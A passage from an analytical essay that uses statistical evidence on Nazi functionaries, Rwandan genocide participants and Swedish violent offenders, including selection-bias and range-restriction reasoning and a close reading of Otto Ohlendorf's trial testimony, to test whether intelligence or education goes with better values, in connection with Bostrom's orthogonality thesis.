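*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how strongly schooling correlates with tested intelligence. The most relevant analysis combined 59 samples with 84,828 people, mostly Americans. The correlation between intelligence in youth and eventual education was 0.56, corrected for measurement error. It was 0.42 when people were tested between the ages of 3 and 10, and 0.61 when they were tested between 19 and 23.

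A correlation of 0.56 between schooling and intelligence is high for psychology but allows many exceptions. Suppose a country's graduates are the 2% of men with the most schooling, and intelligence scores have the usual average of 100 and standard deviation of 15. If both traits follow a bell curve, the graduates would average about 120, and roughly one in twenty would score below 100. If universities had instead admitted the 2% with the highest scores, their graduates would have averaged 136.

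The correlation between education and IQ may have been lower in interwar Germany. When few people can study and money helps decide who does, many of the most able people leave school early and some mediocre children of wealthy parents get degrees. At a correlation of 0.3, graduates would have an average IQ of only 111, and more than one in five would be below 100.

But a degree isn't always a weaker sign of ability where it is rare. Lövdén and colleagues report no robust change in the correlation between education and cognitive ability across studies that measured education between 1929 and 2003. In Norway, the correlation fell from above 0.63 among people born around 1950 to under 0.50 among those born after 1980, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*. The oldest Norwegians in that study reached university age in the late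 1960s, in a much richer country than Weimar Germany, so the American findings from before the war are probably the closer guide. A correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 seems defensible for the Germans.

Lövdén and colleagues also conclude that schooling itself raises cognitive ability. Schooling may change people's values too, for instance if their professors are fierce nationalists. So even a reliable correlation between having a degree and committing atrocities would not isolate the effect of intelligence.

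Test scores would measure ability better than diplomas do. The prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert recorded high scores for most defendants at the first Nuremberg trial, but these men had already risen to the top of a state. Sampling only such people can create a correlation between traits that are unrelated in the population, or hide a real one.

### How selection can create a correlation

Suppose that ability and parental wealth are unrelated among school-leavers, and that either can help someone get into university. A student from a poor family then needs more ability to get in than one from a rich family, so ability and wealth are negatively correlated among students. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) uses this example to explain collider bias, a false association between two traits that appears when a sample is chosen by something both traits influence.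 By this reasoning, the leaders in Wildt's sample may have been abler than the average German graduate, since only about a quarter of them came from families with a university background.

The same thing can happen with ability and scruples. Take 4,000 people in four equal groups:

| | Scrupulous | Ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Less able | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose that half of a population of 4,000 people are able, and that half of the able and half of the less able are ruthless, so the two traits are unrelated. A regime gives a post to anyone who is able, ruthless or both, and turns away only the 1,000 people who are neither. All 1,000 of its less able office-holders are ruthless, but only half of its 2,000 able ones are. A historian who studied only the office-holders would find a correlation of 0.5 between ability and scruples, and might conclude that intelligence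 makes people decent.

The false correlation is even stronger when the qualifying traits are rare. *The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026), a paper on quantum mechanics, gives an example involving two unrelated medical conditions. In a population of 10,000, each condition affects 1,000 people, and 100 people have both. Either condition causes a certain symptom, so 1,900 people have the symptom. Among those 1,900, everyone who lacks one condition has the other, and the correlation between the conditions is −0.9. If ability and ruthlessness were just as rare and unrelated in the population, and either was enough for a post, the correlation between ability and scruples among office-holders would be 0.9.

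Real governments come close to an either-or rule if they want ability in some posts and loyalty in others, as in Zakharov's model. The remembered professors in the earlier example about fame were also selected this way.

If the regime instead requires both traits, it appoints 1,000 of the 4,000 people, all of them able and ruthless. The historian cannot calculate a correlation, because neither trait varies among the office-holders. He also cannot infer how the traits are related in the population. If ability and scruples went together, so that only 50 of the 2,000 able people were ruthless, the regime would have fewer candidates, but its office-holders would still all be able and ruthless.

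To correct for this bias, a historian would need to know how much each trait counted in appointments, which personnel files seldom show. Even researchers with far better data disagree about its effects. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic athletes, leading chess players and Nobel laureates. At the highest adult levels, those who performed best had tended to do worse than their peers when young. Among young and less exceptional performers, early success generally predicts later success. Güllich and colleagues suggest several explanations for how world-class performance develops, including that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.

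Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), replied that the reversal was "the mechanical consequence of selection". Athletes can reach the elite through early brilliance or late improvement, so elite athletes who were unremarkable as children must have improved a lot. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this objection with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It shows that selection alone can produce the reversal, though this doesn't rule out a real difference in how the best performers develop. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* accepts that most young stars do not become adult stars, but warns against concluding that early success is harmful.

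These researchers can at least follow young players who never reached the elite, but nobody measured the scruples of young Germans in 1925 and then tracked which of them rose in the SS.

### How selection can hide a correlation

Selection can also shrink a real correlation. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, demonstrates this with 668 people who had taken both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between their scores on the two tests was 0.66 for the whole group, 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, as a selective college might require, and 0.25 among those who also scored above 29 on the ACT. The correlation shrinks because people who all score highly differ less from one another, so other influences on their scores matter relatively more.

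This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample contains only a narrow band of one trait. When selection depends on one trait alone, a standard formula gives its effect:

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation in the whole population, r is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of the trait in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the population. In the SAT example u was 0.51, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.41, close to the 0.43 in the data. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere.

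Suppose that intelligence and willingness to commit atrocities have a correlation of −0.30 among adults, so that more intelligent people tend to be somewhat less willing. Among senior officials, intelligence varies much less, with a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 15, so the ratio of the standard deviations, u, is 0.4. The correlation among officials is therefore (−0.30 × 0.4) / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0144), or about −0.12.

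A researcher could easily mistake a correlation of −0.12 for no relationship. With 221 officials, the number of leaders in Wildt's sample, the usual test of statistical significance would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 officials, whereas detecting the original −0.30 that often would take about 85 people drawn from the whole population.

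Using education in place of intelligence weakens the correlation further. If schooling is related to willingness only through intelligence, and its correlation with intelligence is 0.56, then the −0.30 correlation becomes −0.17 in the whole population. Among officials whose schooling varies only 0.4 times as much as everyone else's, it falls to −0.07. The researcher would then need about 1,700 officials to detect it. A study of a few hundred educated perpetrators could therefore find "no correlation" between education and brutality even if more intelligent people were clearly less willing to take part.

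The British psychologist Cyril Burt called a similar mistake in education a "time-honoured fallacy". *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that examiners judged an entrance examination by how well it predicted the ranking of the students who were admitted. A weak correlation among those students does not show that the examination failed to separate them from the rejected candidates.

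Functions such as *rangeCorrection* in the R package psych apply the formula in reverse, estimating the full correlation from the restricted one and the two standard deviations. But researchers rarely know both standard deviations, as *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out in a critique of research on employees, where the relevant population is everyone who applied for the job. The correction also magnifies chance error. For 221 officials with an observed correlation of −0.12, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to just above zero. After correction with a u of 0.4, it would run from about −0.55 to 0.02, so the relationship in the population could be strong or absent.

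The correction would not be valid anyway for an organisation that also chose its members for fanaticism or ruthlessness, because the formula corrects for selection on only one trait. Historians who have information only about the people appointed cannot tell whether the appointments created, reversed or hid a correlation.

These problems don't undermine the possibility claim, which needs only one able planner who wanted the killing for its own sake. What a man planned and how well it worked are better evidence of his ability than a degree, which is weak evidence. Evidence drawn only from people who reached the top can't support a claim about correlation, whether that claim is that intelligence and values are independent or, as Aaronson holds, that they go together.

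## Studies that compare perpetrators with everyone else

When the German army examined a recruit, it recorded his schooling, religion, father's occupation and membership of any Nazi organisation. These records cover men who never joined such an organisation as well as men who did, so they provide the comparison group that a study of leaders lacks.

### Soldiers who joined the Nazi Party

In *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, Blum and de Bromhead (2017) used these records to study 13,962 soldiers below officer rank who served between 1936 and 1945. More than nine in ten were conscripts. About 2% belonged to the Nazi Party, another 2% to the SS and 6.5% to the SA, the party's mass paramilitary force.

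Men from better-off families were more likely to have joined the Nazi Party, the SS and the SA. The odds of party membership were 1.8 times as high for sons of fathers in high-status occupations as for sons of fathers in low-status ones. The odds ratio was 2.1 for the SS and 1.4 for the SA. These figures adjust for age, religion, home district and the size of a man's home town. Adjusting for schooling as well lowers the ratio for the party to 1.5.

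Blum and de Bromhead conclude that members were better educated too. Their estimates support this, but are too uncertain to rule out schooling having no effect on membership of the party or the SS. Although the sample is large, the comparison group is small. They compare each level of schooling with men who had no school-leaving qualification, who made up only 1.6% of the soldiers, or roughly 230 men. At the average rate of membership, about five of them would have belonged to the party.

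A more useful comparison is between men who had attended advanced schools, which prepared pupils for university, and men with only basic schooling, who made up more than half of the sample. Subtracting one published estimate from the other gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 for the party and 1.5 for both the SS and the SA. These ratios are also uncertain, because about 820 soldiers had attended an advanced school, and at the average rate only 17 of them would have been party members.

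Religion made a larger difference than schooling. A Catholic soldier's odds of belonging to the Nazi Party were about half those of a Protestant, and his odds of belonging to the SS were less than a third. Few people would explain this by a difference in intelligence. The community a man grew up in evidently affected his politics a great deal.

The study's main weakness is that it leaves out officers. Blum and de Bromhead acknowledge that many of the more prominent party members served as officers. Many of the best-educated men of military age did too. This range restriction would tend to hide a relationship between schooling and party membership, whether positive or negative. The soldiers also came from a single military district in north-western Germany, and most of those in the sample were Catholic.

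Blum and de Bromhead also compared party members' occupations with their fathers'. On a five-step scale, members had risen about 0.2 steps further than comparable non-members. But the members had already trained for better jobs than their fathers held, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for this training. A summary of the research in The Conversation describes the members as people "already making their way in life".

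That description does not fit easily with Gläßel and Scharpf's account, in which people with stalled careers take on a regime's dirty work. Both findings can be true, since joining a party requires far less of a person than joining a unit that shoots civilians. A rising young clerk might join the party to protect his career prospects and have no reason to go further.

### Eleven million membership cards

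In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised the surviving membership cards of about 11 million Nazi Party members and compared the members with census data on the German population. The earliest members were mostly middle-class men. As the party grew, new members came to resemble their neighbours more closely in occupation, religion and sex. Some convergence was inevitable, because the party eventually took in about one German adult in six.

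The census comparison does not cover schooling, but the cards record some academic titles, and 0.9% of the members had a doctorate. Among Wildt's leaders of the Reich Security Main Office the share was one third, so their odds of having one were about 55 times those of party members in general. Doctorates therefore distinguished the leaders from other Nazis as well as from other Germans. This is what one would expect if education affected who rose to the top much more than it affected who joined.

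Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members were younger and better educated than other Nazi Party members, and more often worked in academic, legal or medical professions. They also seem to have been more committed, since 39% of their membership portraits show them wearing Nazi insignia, compared with 30% for other members.

Some of the difference in education probably comes from selection. The SS required educational qualifications for its higher ranks. The study included roughly 46,000 SS men, out of several times that many members, and the researchers identified many of them from a database built on the SS's official gazette, which recorded ranks and promotions. Men who made a career in the SS were presumably more likely to appear in the gazette than low-ranking guards, so the comparison may be partly between SS officers and ordinary party members.

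Teachers and civil servants were prominent in the rush to join the party after the election of March 1933. In municipalities where at least one teacher had already joined, the party's share of the population then grew by 0.9 percentage points more than in other municipalities that already had members. For doctors, the difference was 0.6 points. Respected local people may have made membership look acceptable, or branches that included a teacher may already have been larger and more active. Bosshart and colleagues describe the pattern without claiming that teachers caused it.

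None of these figures measures participation in killing. Most party members never killed anyone, and many of the men who shot Jews in occupied Poland were not members. Membership is also an imprecise sign of what a person wanted. In 1934, 580 members wrote essays for a competition on why they had joined, and only 26% of the essays gave antisemitism as a reason. The writers were mostly early enthusiasts, so later members may have had even weaker political motives. A higher rate of membership among educated Germans would show that they adapted to the regime, approved of it or both, but not how many would have taken part in its crimes.

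### Neighbours in the Rwandan genocide

Research on Rwanda comes much closer to measuring participation in killing. Over about 100 days in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The political scientist Omar McDoom estimates that one in five men of the Hutu majority committed at least one act of violence. Because so many people took part, researchers can compare perpetrators and non-perpetrators who lived on the same hillside.

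Interviews with perpetrators alone cannot show whether they differ from everyone else. The political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 men and women who had confessed and been sentenced, and concluded that Rwanda's killers were "ordinary in all but the crimes they committed". Other researchers who interviewed killers formed the same impression.

Verwimp (2005), in *An Economic Profile of Peasant Perpetrators of Genocide*, used a survey from before the genocide that recorded the income, land and crops of rural households between 1989 and 1992. In 2000, Verwimp traced 350 of these households and found out which of their members had taken part. Age, sex, household income and the amount of land a household rented all helped to predict participation. People who earned money from work outside the family farm were more likely to become perpetrators, which counts against the idea that the killers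 were mainly people with nothing to lose.

In Verwimp's data, literacy did not predict participation in the genocide. This is the most direct evidence on education and individual participation, and it is consistent with the no-correlation claim among Rwandan peasants. But it is a weak test, because nearly everyone in the sample was a farmer, and literacy separates people with a few years of primary school from people with none. It does not distinguish a lawyer or a teacher from a farmer who could read. In a sample of 350 households, even a fairly large difference between literate and illiterate people might not reach statistical significance.

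McDoom (2013), in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, studied one rural community. A local court had listed all 3,426 people who lived there in April 1994, and research assistants mapped their homes. About 24% of the adult Hutu men came under suspicion. McDoom counted people as participants if they had joined at least one group that killed someone, and compared them with the other Hutu men aged 15 and over.

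The odds of taking part were at least six times as high for heads of households as for other men, and men between 25 and 44 were more likely to join in than men in their teens and early twenties. A man's odds also rose by about 4% for each additional percentage point of convicted killers among the people living within 100 metres of him. Ten additional points would therefore raise his odds by nearly half, which is similar to the estimated difference in SS membership between German soldiers with advanced and basic schooling.

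McDoom attributes the effect to influence, since people who live close together talk, drink and work together. The same pattern could arise if the leaders of an attack recruited house by house, or if relatives and neighbours were already alike. Accusers may also have named whole families. McDoom reduced this last problem by checking the court's list of suspects against a separate list from prisoners who had confessed.

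His data include no measure of education, and he had to estimate social status from where a man lived. The study therefore cannot show whether schooling made a difference. But it suggests that researchers could mistake the effect of a neighbourhood for the effect of schooling if educated people tended to live near one another and near the officials who organised the attacks.

### Places with more education

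This possibility affects the best-known statistical evidence on education and the genocide. Friedman (2013), in *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide*, compared 145 communes, the local government districts of the time. She examined how the number of people whom local courts accused of crimes committed during the genocide related to education and employment figures from the 1991 census.

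On average, the number of people accused equaled 14% of a commune's Hutu population. The figure was 2.5 percentage points higher, an increase of about 18%, in communes where Hutu education was one standard deviation higher. Participation was 4 points lower where the share of Hutu with formal jobs was one standard deviation higher. The education of Tutsi residents made no clear difference. The sociologist Wahutu describes similar research by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who also found that violence was often worse where more people were educated.

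Friedman points out that screening is less of a problem here than in studies of terrorism because the organisers wanted everyone to take part. Radio stations invited all listeners to join, and most killers used farm tools that required no training.

The comparison of communes has a different weakness, which Friedman also acknowledges. It shows that more people took part in places with more education, but not that the educated people were the ones who took part. Two invented communes of 1,000 adults each illustrate the difference:

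| | Commune A | Commune B |
|---|---|---|
| Educated adults | 100 | 300 |
| Share of them who take part | 5% | 10% |
| Other adults | 900 | 700 |
| Share of them who take part | 10% | 20% |
| Participation in the whole commune | 9.5% | 17% |

In both communes, educated people are half as likely as others to take part, yet participation is much higher in commune B, where more people are educated. This could happen if commune B lay near a town with a determined mayor and several schools. Inferring individual behaviour from such averages is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

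The findings on work show that the danger is real. Friedman found less participation in communes with more employment, whereas Verwimp found that individuals who earned money off the farm were more likely to take part. Both results may be correct. A busy labour market could discourage violence across a commune, for example by giving jobless men hope of work, even if people who already had jobs were more willing than others to join in.

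The records probably undercount perpetrators where the killing was most thorough, because an accusation required a witness and witnesses were scarcest there. More than a third of the accusations concerned only property crimes such as looting, although Friedman found a similar pattern when she counted violent crimes alone. Better-educated communes might also have kept fuller court records, which would make their share of the perpetrators look larger than it was.

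### Intelligence and violent crime in Sweden

The German and Rwandan studies measure schooling or literacy. The best evidence that uses a good measure of intelligence itself concerns ordinary violence in a peaceful country. Sweden gave nearly all young men an intelligence test when it called them up for military service, and it keeps a national register of criminal convictions. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the test results to the register for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975.

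The army's test scored each man from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Men with no conviction for violence averaged about 5.2, and men with at least one averaged 3.8. Those guilty of homicide averaged 3.6. The proportion of men with a conviction fell steadily as scores rose.

In Frisell and colleagues' model, a man with an average score had roughly a 5.5% chance of a violent conviction by 2009. The chance was about 11% for a man one standard deviation below the average and about 2.4% for a man one standard deviation above it. The corresponding correlation between test scores and having a conviction is only about −0.18, because most men at every level of ability had no conviction. The difference in risk is still large, and chance cannot explain it in a sample of this size.

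A poor or violent home might both lower a boy's test score and lead him into crime, in which case low ability would accompany violence without contributing to it. Taking account of family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town barely changed the association. Frisell and colleagues then compared brothers, who share much more of their upbringing than these records capture. Among 119,195 pairs of full brothers, the association was about half as strong. If a man had the average 5.5% chance of violent crime, a brother who scored one standard deviation lower would have a chance of about 8%, instead of the 11% implied by the original association.

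Some of this drop is an artefact. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so luck on the day of the test accounts for a larger share of the difference between their scores than it would between two strangers' scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, for a test of plausible accuracy, this alone should have shrunk their coefficient from −0.19 to between −0.14 and −0.17, but it shrank to −0.10. Something that brothers share, such as the way their parents raised them, must explain the rest.

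Even the remaining association may not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers differ in impulsiveness as well as ability, and comparing them cannot separate the two. If less able men also tend to be more impulsive, impulsiveness could explain their crimes.

Abler offenders may also escape conviction more often. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, and that this accounts for part of the association. For it to account for all of the association, the courts would have to convict men one standard deviation below the average in ability at more than four times the rate of equally violent men one standard deviation above it. Earlier research also found that less able people report more delinquency of their own, although abler people may also be better at concealing things from researchers.

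A list of cases would be misleading here too. About one in six of the men with violent convictions, around 8,000 people, probably scored above the middle band of the test. A list of them would be far longer than any list of educated war criminals that anyone has assembled, yet intelligence and violence are clearly related in this population.

### Conduct and character

A conviction records what someone did, which depends on more than his values. If two men are equally callous, the one who is desperate for money or bad at controlling his temper may be more likely to commit a crime. The no-correlation claim is about values, so measures of character ought to test it more directly than convictions do.

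Psychologists have compared intelligence with the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. The correlations are mostly close to zero, as they are for agreeable traits such as compassion. Taken at face value, these results are fairly good evidence that intelligence and values are uncorrelated. But most of the research relies on questionnaires, and an intelligent manipulator may see which answers would make him look bad and avoid them.

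If the questionnaires are even roughly accurate, something other than kindness must explain the more intelligent Swedes' lower rate of violence. They may have had more self-control, better jobs or a clearer idea of what they would lose if convicted. Among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent could even be more prone to violence. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies that found this, though they doubt that it matters much in the population as a whole.

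### Whether education improves people's goals

These studies can partly test Aaronson's hope that learning improves people's goals. If education makes people less willing to hurt others, educated people should avoid violence whether the state punishes it or demands it. If education mainly gives people more to lose, they should avoid violence that leads to prison but might join in when refusing would endanger their careers.

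The evidence fits the second account better. In Sweden, more able men were much less likely to commit crimes that sent them to jail. In Germany, better-educated soldiers seem to have been somewhat more likely to join the organisations of a regime that controlled jobs and promotions. In Rwanda, literate peasants took part about as often as illiterate ones. Rebellion against a state resembles crime in who takes part. According to research that Friedman cites, people with few other economic options were the most likely to volunteer for rebel groups in Sierra Leone's civil war.

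Friedman estimated the effects of education and employment together, which allows a slightly sharper test. If education reduced violence only by getting people jobs, it should make little difference once employment is held constant. If it also improved people's goals, more educated communes should have had less participation than other communes with the same level of employment, but they had more. The education of Hutu without formal jobs seemed to matter most, which suggests that some of them had expected a better life than they got. These results are based on averages for communes, so they cannot rule out that education made individuals less willing to kill.

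Another possible explanation is obedience. Committing a crime usually means breaking rules, whereas taking part in a genocide organised by a state usually means following instructions. People who accept authority are more likely to stay in school, and school may also teach people to accept it. The same obedience might keep a person from stealing in Stockholm and lead him to turn up at a roadblock in Rwanda when the mayor sent for him. On this view, education can affect people's values without improving them, because the effects of obedience depend on who gives the orders.

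The effect of schooling on values also depends on what pupils are taught. Bosshart and colleagues cite research showing that governments have used schools to produce compliant citizens and shape political beliefs. Germans who spent longer in school after 1933 received more Nazi teaching as well as more mathematics. Education may therefore have no single average effect on values, since a year in one school system can push people in the opposite direction from a year in another.

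Comparing people with more and less schooling cannot show whether schooling itself affects crime, because the two groups differed before they left school. Economists avoid this problem by studying reforms that raise the school-leaving age. Children born just after the cut-off date have to stay in school longer than children born just before it, but the two groups are otherwise alike. Researchers comparing such groups in the United States and Britain have generally found that extra schooling reduces crime.

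This is good evidence that schooling changes conduct, but the reforms kept teenagers in classrooms, raised their later wages and exposed them to more teaching, and any of these could have reduced crime. If crime fell only during the extra year of school, that would suggest supervision was the cause. A lasting drop in theft could come from higher wages. A lasting drop in violence among people who earned no more than before would be better evidence of improved values, though it could also come from greater self-control.

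Even that result would come from countries where the law forbade the violence. No government that ordered a massacre had first raised the school-leaving age for a randomly chosen group. The closest substitutes are the studies in Germany and Rwanda, which lack either a good measure of ability or a reliable record of who killed. They give little support to the claim that education makes people refuse to take part, but they are too imprecise to show that it has no such effect. A modest tendency among educated people to refuse could easily go undetected in samples of 350 peasant households or a few hundred party members.

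The table gives the main estimates. The German schooling figures are differences between published estimates, and the Swedish percentages are approximate values from the fitted model.

| Setting and outcome | Comparison group | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Nazi Party membership | Other soldiers below officer rank | Higher with advanced than with basic schooling; odds ratio about 1.8, very uncertain |
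| Germany, SS membership | Other soldiers below officer rank | Higher with advanced than with basic schooling; odds ratio about 1.5, very uncertain |
| Rwanda, individual participation in the genocide | Other members of 350 rural households | No detectable difference by literacy |
| Rwanda, people accused in each commune | Other communes | Higher with more Hutu education; 2.5 points per standard deviation, on an average of 14% |
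| Sweden, conviction for violence | Other men born in 1961–1975 | Higher with lower intelligence; from about 5.5% to 11% for one standard deviation |
| Sweden, conviction for violence | Full brothers | Higher with lower intelligence; from about 5.5% to 8% for one standard deviation |

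## Whether the perpetrators' aims were arbitrary, given the motives humans share

The comparisons so far record what people did or which organisations they joined. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and one act can serve several different ones. Suppose an educated official in Berlin arranges the deportation of a town's Jews. He may be after a promotion. He may believe, wrongly, that the Jews are helping an enemy who is about to destroy his country. He may care about Germans and nobody else. Or he may simply want Jews dead. These explanations differ in what would make him stop:

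| Reading | What he wants for its own sake | What would make him stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goals | Career, status, belonging | A better post elsewhere, or disgrace for taking part |
| False beliefs | Safety for himself and others | Learning that the victims are no threat |
| Concern for one group only | The good of his own group | Finding that the killing harms the group |
| Destruction | The victims' deaths | Force, or something he wants even more |

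If a perpetrator wants much the same things as his neighbours, he is weak evidence about which final goals can accompany intelligence. He must value his victims' lives less than something such as a promotion, but it is hard to know how unusual that makes him, because few of his neighbours faced the choice. If he acts on false beliefs, his actions partly reflect poor reasoning, since Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence and a man who is badly wrong about who threatens him has predicted badly.

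Only the last two readings clearly give him different final goals from someone who cares about people in general. A man who cares only about his own group lacks that wider concern, and a man who wants deaths for their own sake has a goal the other person doesn't share. Either reading would support the possibility claim, the second more clearly.

### Functionaries and believers

The picture of the obedient official that spread after Eichmann's trial is close to the first reading. Hannah Arendt wrote of the "banality of evil", and the historian Raul Hilberg portrayed the perpetrators as parts of a smoothly running modern bureaucracy. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team describes the popular version, in which the official saw himself as a small cog, did his tasks conscientiously and felt no responsibility for the result. Many perpetrators said this in their own defence, which is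 a reason to be wary of it.

Wildt rejects this picture for the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, and part of his evidence is that they responded to failure by enlarging their plans. A functionary might have been glad to shelve a project that kept failing. In October 1939 Himmler ordered the removal of a million Jews and Poles from western Poland, but the plan collapsed because there were too few trains and nowhere to put the people. The next year the office planned to ship more than three million Jews to Madagascar, which could not have fed them and which German ships could not reach while Britain controlled the sea. By December 1940 Himmler was speaking of deporting nearly six million.

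This is good evidence that the office as a whole was committed to removing the Jews. It is weaker evidence about what each man wanted for its own sake, since an ambitious official will also propose bigger plans if his superiors like them. On Wildt's account, the lasting aim was a Europe without Jews, and the office turned to murder after deportation had failed. None of its later leaders had envisaged systematic annihilation as a student.

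Wildt does not claim that ideology was their only motive. In Arndt's summary, the men believed in a racial mission, longed to act on it directly, and found careers in the Nazi state that the Depression had denied them. Wildt follows several members of the Black Hand, a far-right student group in Leipzig that still opposed the Nazis in 1933, into posts in the Reich Security Main Office. Career openings may well have changed their minds about the party. But ambition less easily explains why physicians like Ehlich and Weinmann gave up their practices. *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred* says that such men dedicated their careers to an ideology they had chosen. For most of them, acting on their convictions also advanced their careers, so only a case in which the two motives conflicted could show which mattered more.

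### Otto Ohlendorf

Ohlendorf's career includes a few such conflicts. He was a farm owner's son who studied law and economics and hoped for an academic post. In PHDN's *Otto Ohlendorf*, the judge who presided at his trial writes that Ohlendorf and the former minister Hjalmar Schacht had the highest IQs among the Nuremberg prisoners, though the judge gives no scores. Ohlendorf's testimony fills much of the published trial record, Military Tribunal II's *The Einsatzgruppen Case*.

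He was on trial for his life when he gave it. In the judgment, which Famous Trials' *Otto Ohlendorf* reproduces in part, the court credits him with being forthright about the killings, but he could still have misled others, or himself, about his motives.

Ambition explains fairly well how he came to the SS intelligence service. Opponents within the party had blocked his academic plans, and in 1936 his former professor helped him get a post there as an economics specialist. But he had joined the party as a teenager in 1925, when membership offered few rewards. He also twice turned down a posting to Russia, and went only when Heydrich ordered it a third time. His reasons were not moral. He said he was neither a soldier nor a policeman and had a proper job to do in Berlin. A man who cared only about rising in the SS would probably have accepted sooner.

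In court he relied heavily on the second reading. He said the order to kill Jews in the occupied Soviet Union was meant to protect Germany, because Jews were the bearers of Bolshevism, and he claimed they held up to 90% of the leading posts in the Crimea. Even if that figure were right, it would not show that most Jews were officials, just as Wildt's two thirds does not show that most graduates were perpetrators. As an economist, he should have noticed that in a region with 1,000 such posts and 60,000 Jews, Jews could hold 900 of the posts while 98.5% of them held none. The defence's own expert, the criminal law professor Reinhard Maurach, called the defendants' beliefs about Jews and Bolshevism a delusion, and argued that the judges should consider how far such an error reduced their guilt.

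Some of what Ohlendorf's unit did is hard to explain as a mistake about a threat. In the south of the Soviet Union it came across two small communities, the Karaites and the Krimchaks. Berlin ordered the unit to spare the Karaites, who practised a form of Judaism but in its view had no Jewish ancestry, and to kill the Krimchaks, whom it considered Jews by descent. Ohlendorf agreed that the only difference was "blood". He also said that nobody in his unit examined whether the victims were dangerous, because that was not part of the task, though someone who kills purely out of fear has every reason to find out where the danger lies. To justify killing Roma, he cited accounts of their spying in the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648.

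The second reading can still hold if the false belief was about heredity. Nazi doctrine held that Jewish descent itself inclined people to Bolshevism, and Ohlendorf said as much. If he believed this, he did not need to look at anyone's conduct.

His answer about the children is more revealing. When the prosecutor asked what threat they posed, he replied that the order was meant to achieve "permanent security", because the children of murdered parents would grow up to be as dangerous as their parents. The prediction isn't absurd, but his argument uses the murder of the parents to justify murdering the children, and it could persuade only someone who gave the children's lives almost no weight.

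Ohlendorf gave his own men's feelings a good deal of weight. He said that during Himmler's visit to Nikolaev, in southern Ukraine, in October 1941, he complained of the inhuman burden on the men who had to shoot civilians. He brought in distant units to share the work of large executions. He also said that he could have escaped the command by feigning illness, but that this would have betrayed the 500 men under him. According to PHDN, he kept a physician to treat the "psychological injuries" that his men suffered from unloading corpses from the gas vans. This is what one would expect of a man who cared about his own group but not about people outside it.

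The prosecution favoured the fourth reading and called the crime "massacre for its own sake". We can test this by looking at cases where killing conflicted with another goal. Before Himmler's visit to Nikolaev, Ohlendorf's unit had spared many Jewish workers because killing them would have disrupted the local economy and so hurt the army. Himmler ordered their deaths, even against the army's wishes. On this evidence, Himmler fits the fourth reading better than Ohlendorf does. The test isn't conclusive, since a person can want something for its own sake and still postpone it for something he wants more.

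Ohlendorf also testified that he barred any man who seemed to enjoy the executions from taking part in more. If true, this shows a concern for discipline, but it is little evidence about final goals, because people can want a thing for its own sake and still hate the work it takes.

The testimony in the Military Tribunal II record best fits the third reading, combined with false beliefs that Ohlendorf had little wish to correct. On that reading, he was a capable planner whose final goals left out most of humanity, which supports the possibility claim if goals can be bad because of what they omit. The stricter standard requires him to have wanted the deaths for their own sake, and he is not a clear case of that, even though he is unusually well documented.

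### A tight cluster and a wide span

Even a perpetrator who wanted the deaths for their own sake would have wanted something other people can recognise, since hatred and revenge are old and common motives. Armstrong imagines an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, and remarks that vengeful humans already behave rather like this.

Bostrom would expect this. He asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster". He compares Arendt with Benny Hill, a British television comedian, and says their personalities seem vastly different because people judge them on a scale made for human beings. Someone who saw their brains side by side, he says, might not be able to tell whose was whose.

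The similarity of human brains is not a very good argument that humans have similar goals. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can have profound effects. Two identical computers can also run very different programs. His evolutionary argument is better. Any creature that evolved, even on another planet, would probably care about things like food, injury, predators and offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Ohlendorf's stated motives of loyalty to his men, fear of an attack and concern for the long-term safety of his own people would fit easily on this list.

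Armstrong calls the space of human motivations "vast". He writes that humanity includes foot-fetishists, saints, serial killers, firefighters, self-cannibals and "instinctive accountants", along with the many people who used to enjoy public torture and executions. He and Bostrom can both be right, since human motivations may vary widely by human standards and still cover only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

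But Armstrong's list probably exaggerates the variety of final goals. It includes firefighting, which is a job someone may do to save lives, to be admired or to earn a pension. It also includes split brains, which are a medical condition. A few paragraphs later, Armstrong says that instrumental goals seem "far more varied in humans than final goals". The perpetrators, for example, drew up deportation timetables, registers of ancestry and specifications for gas vans, all to serve a few familiar ends.

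### Armstrong's argument from bureaucracy

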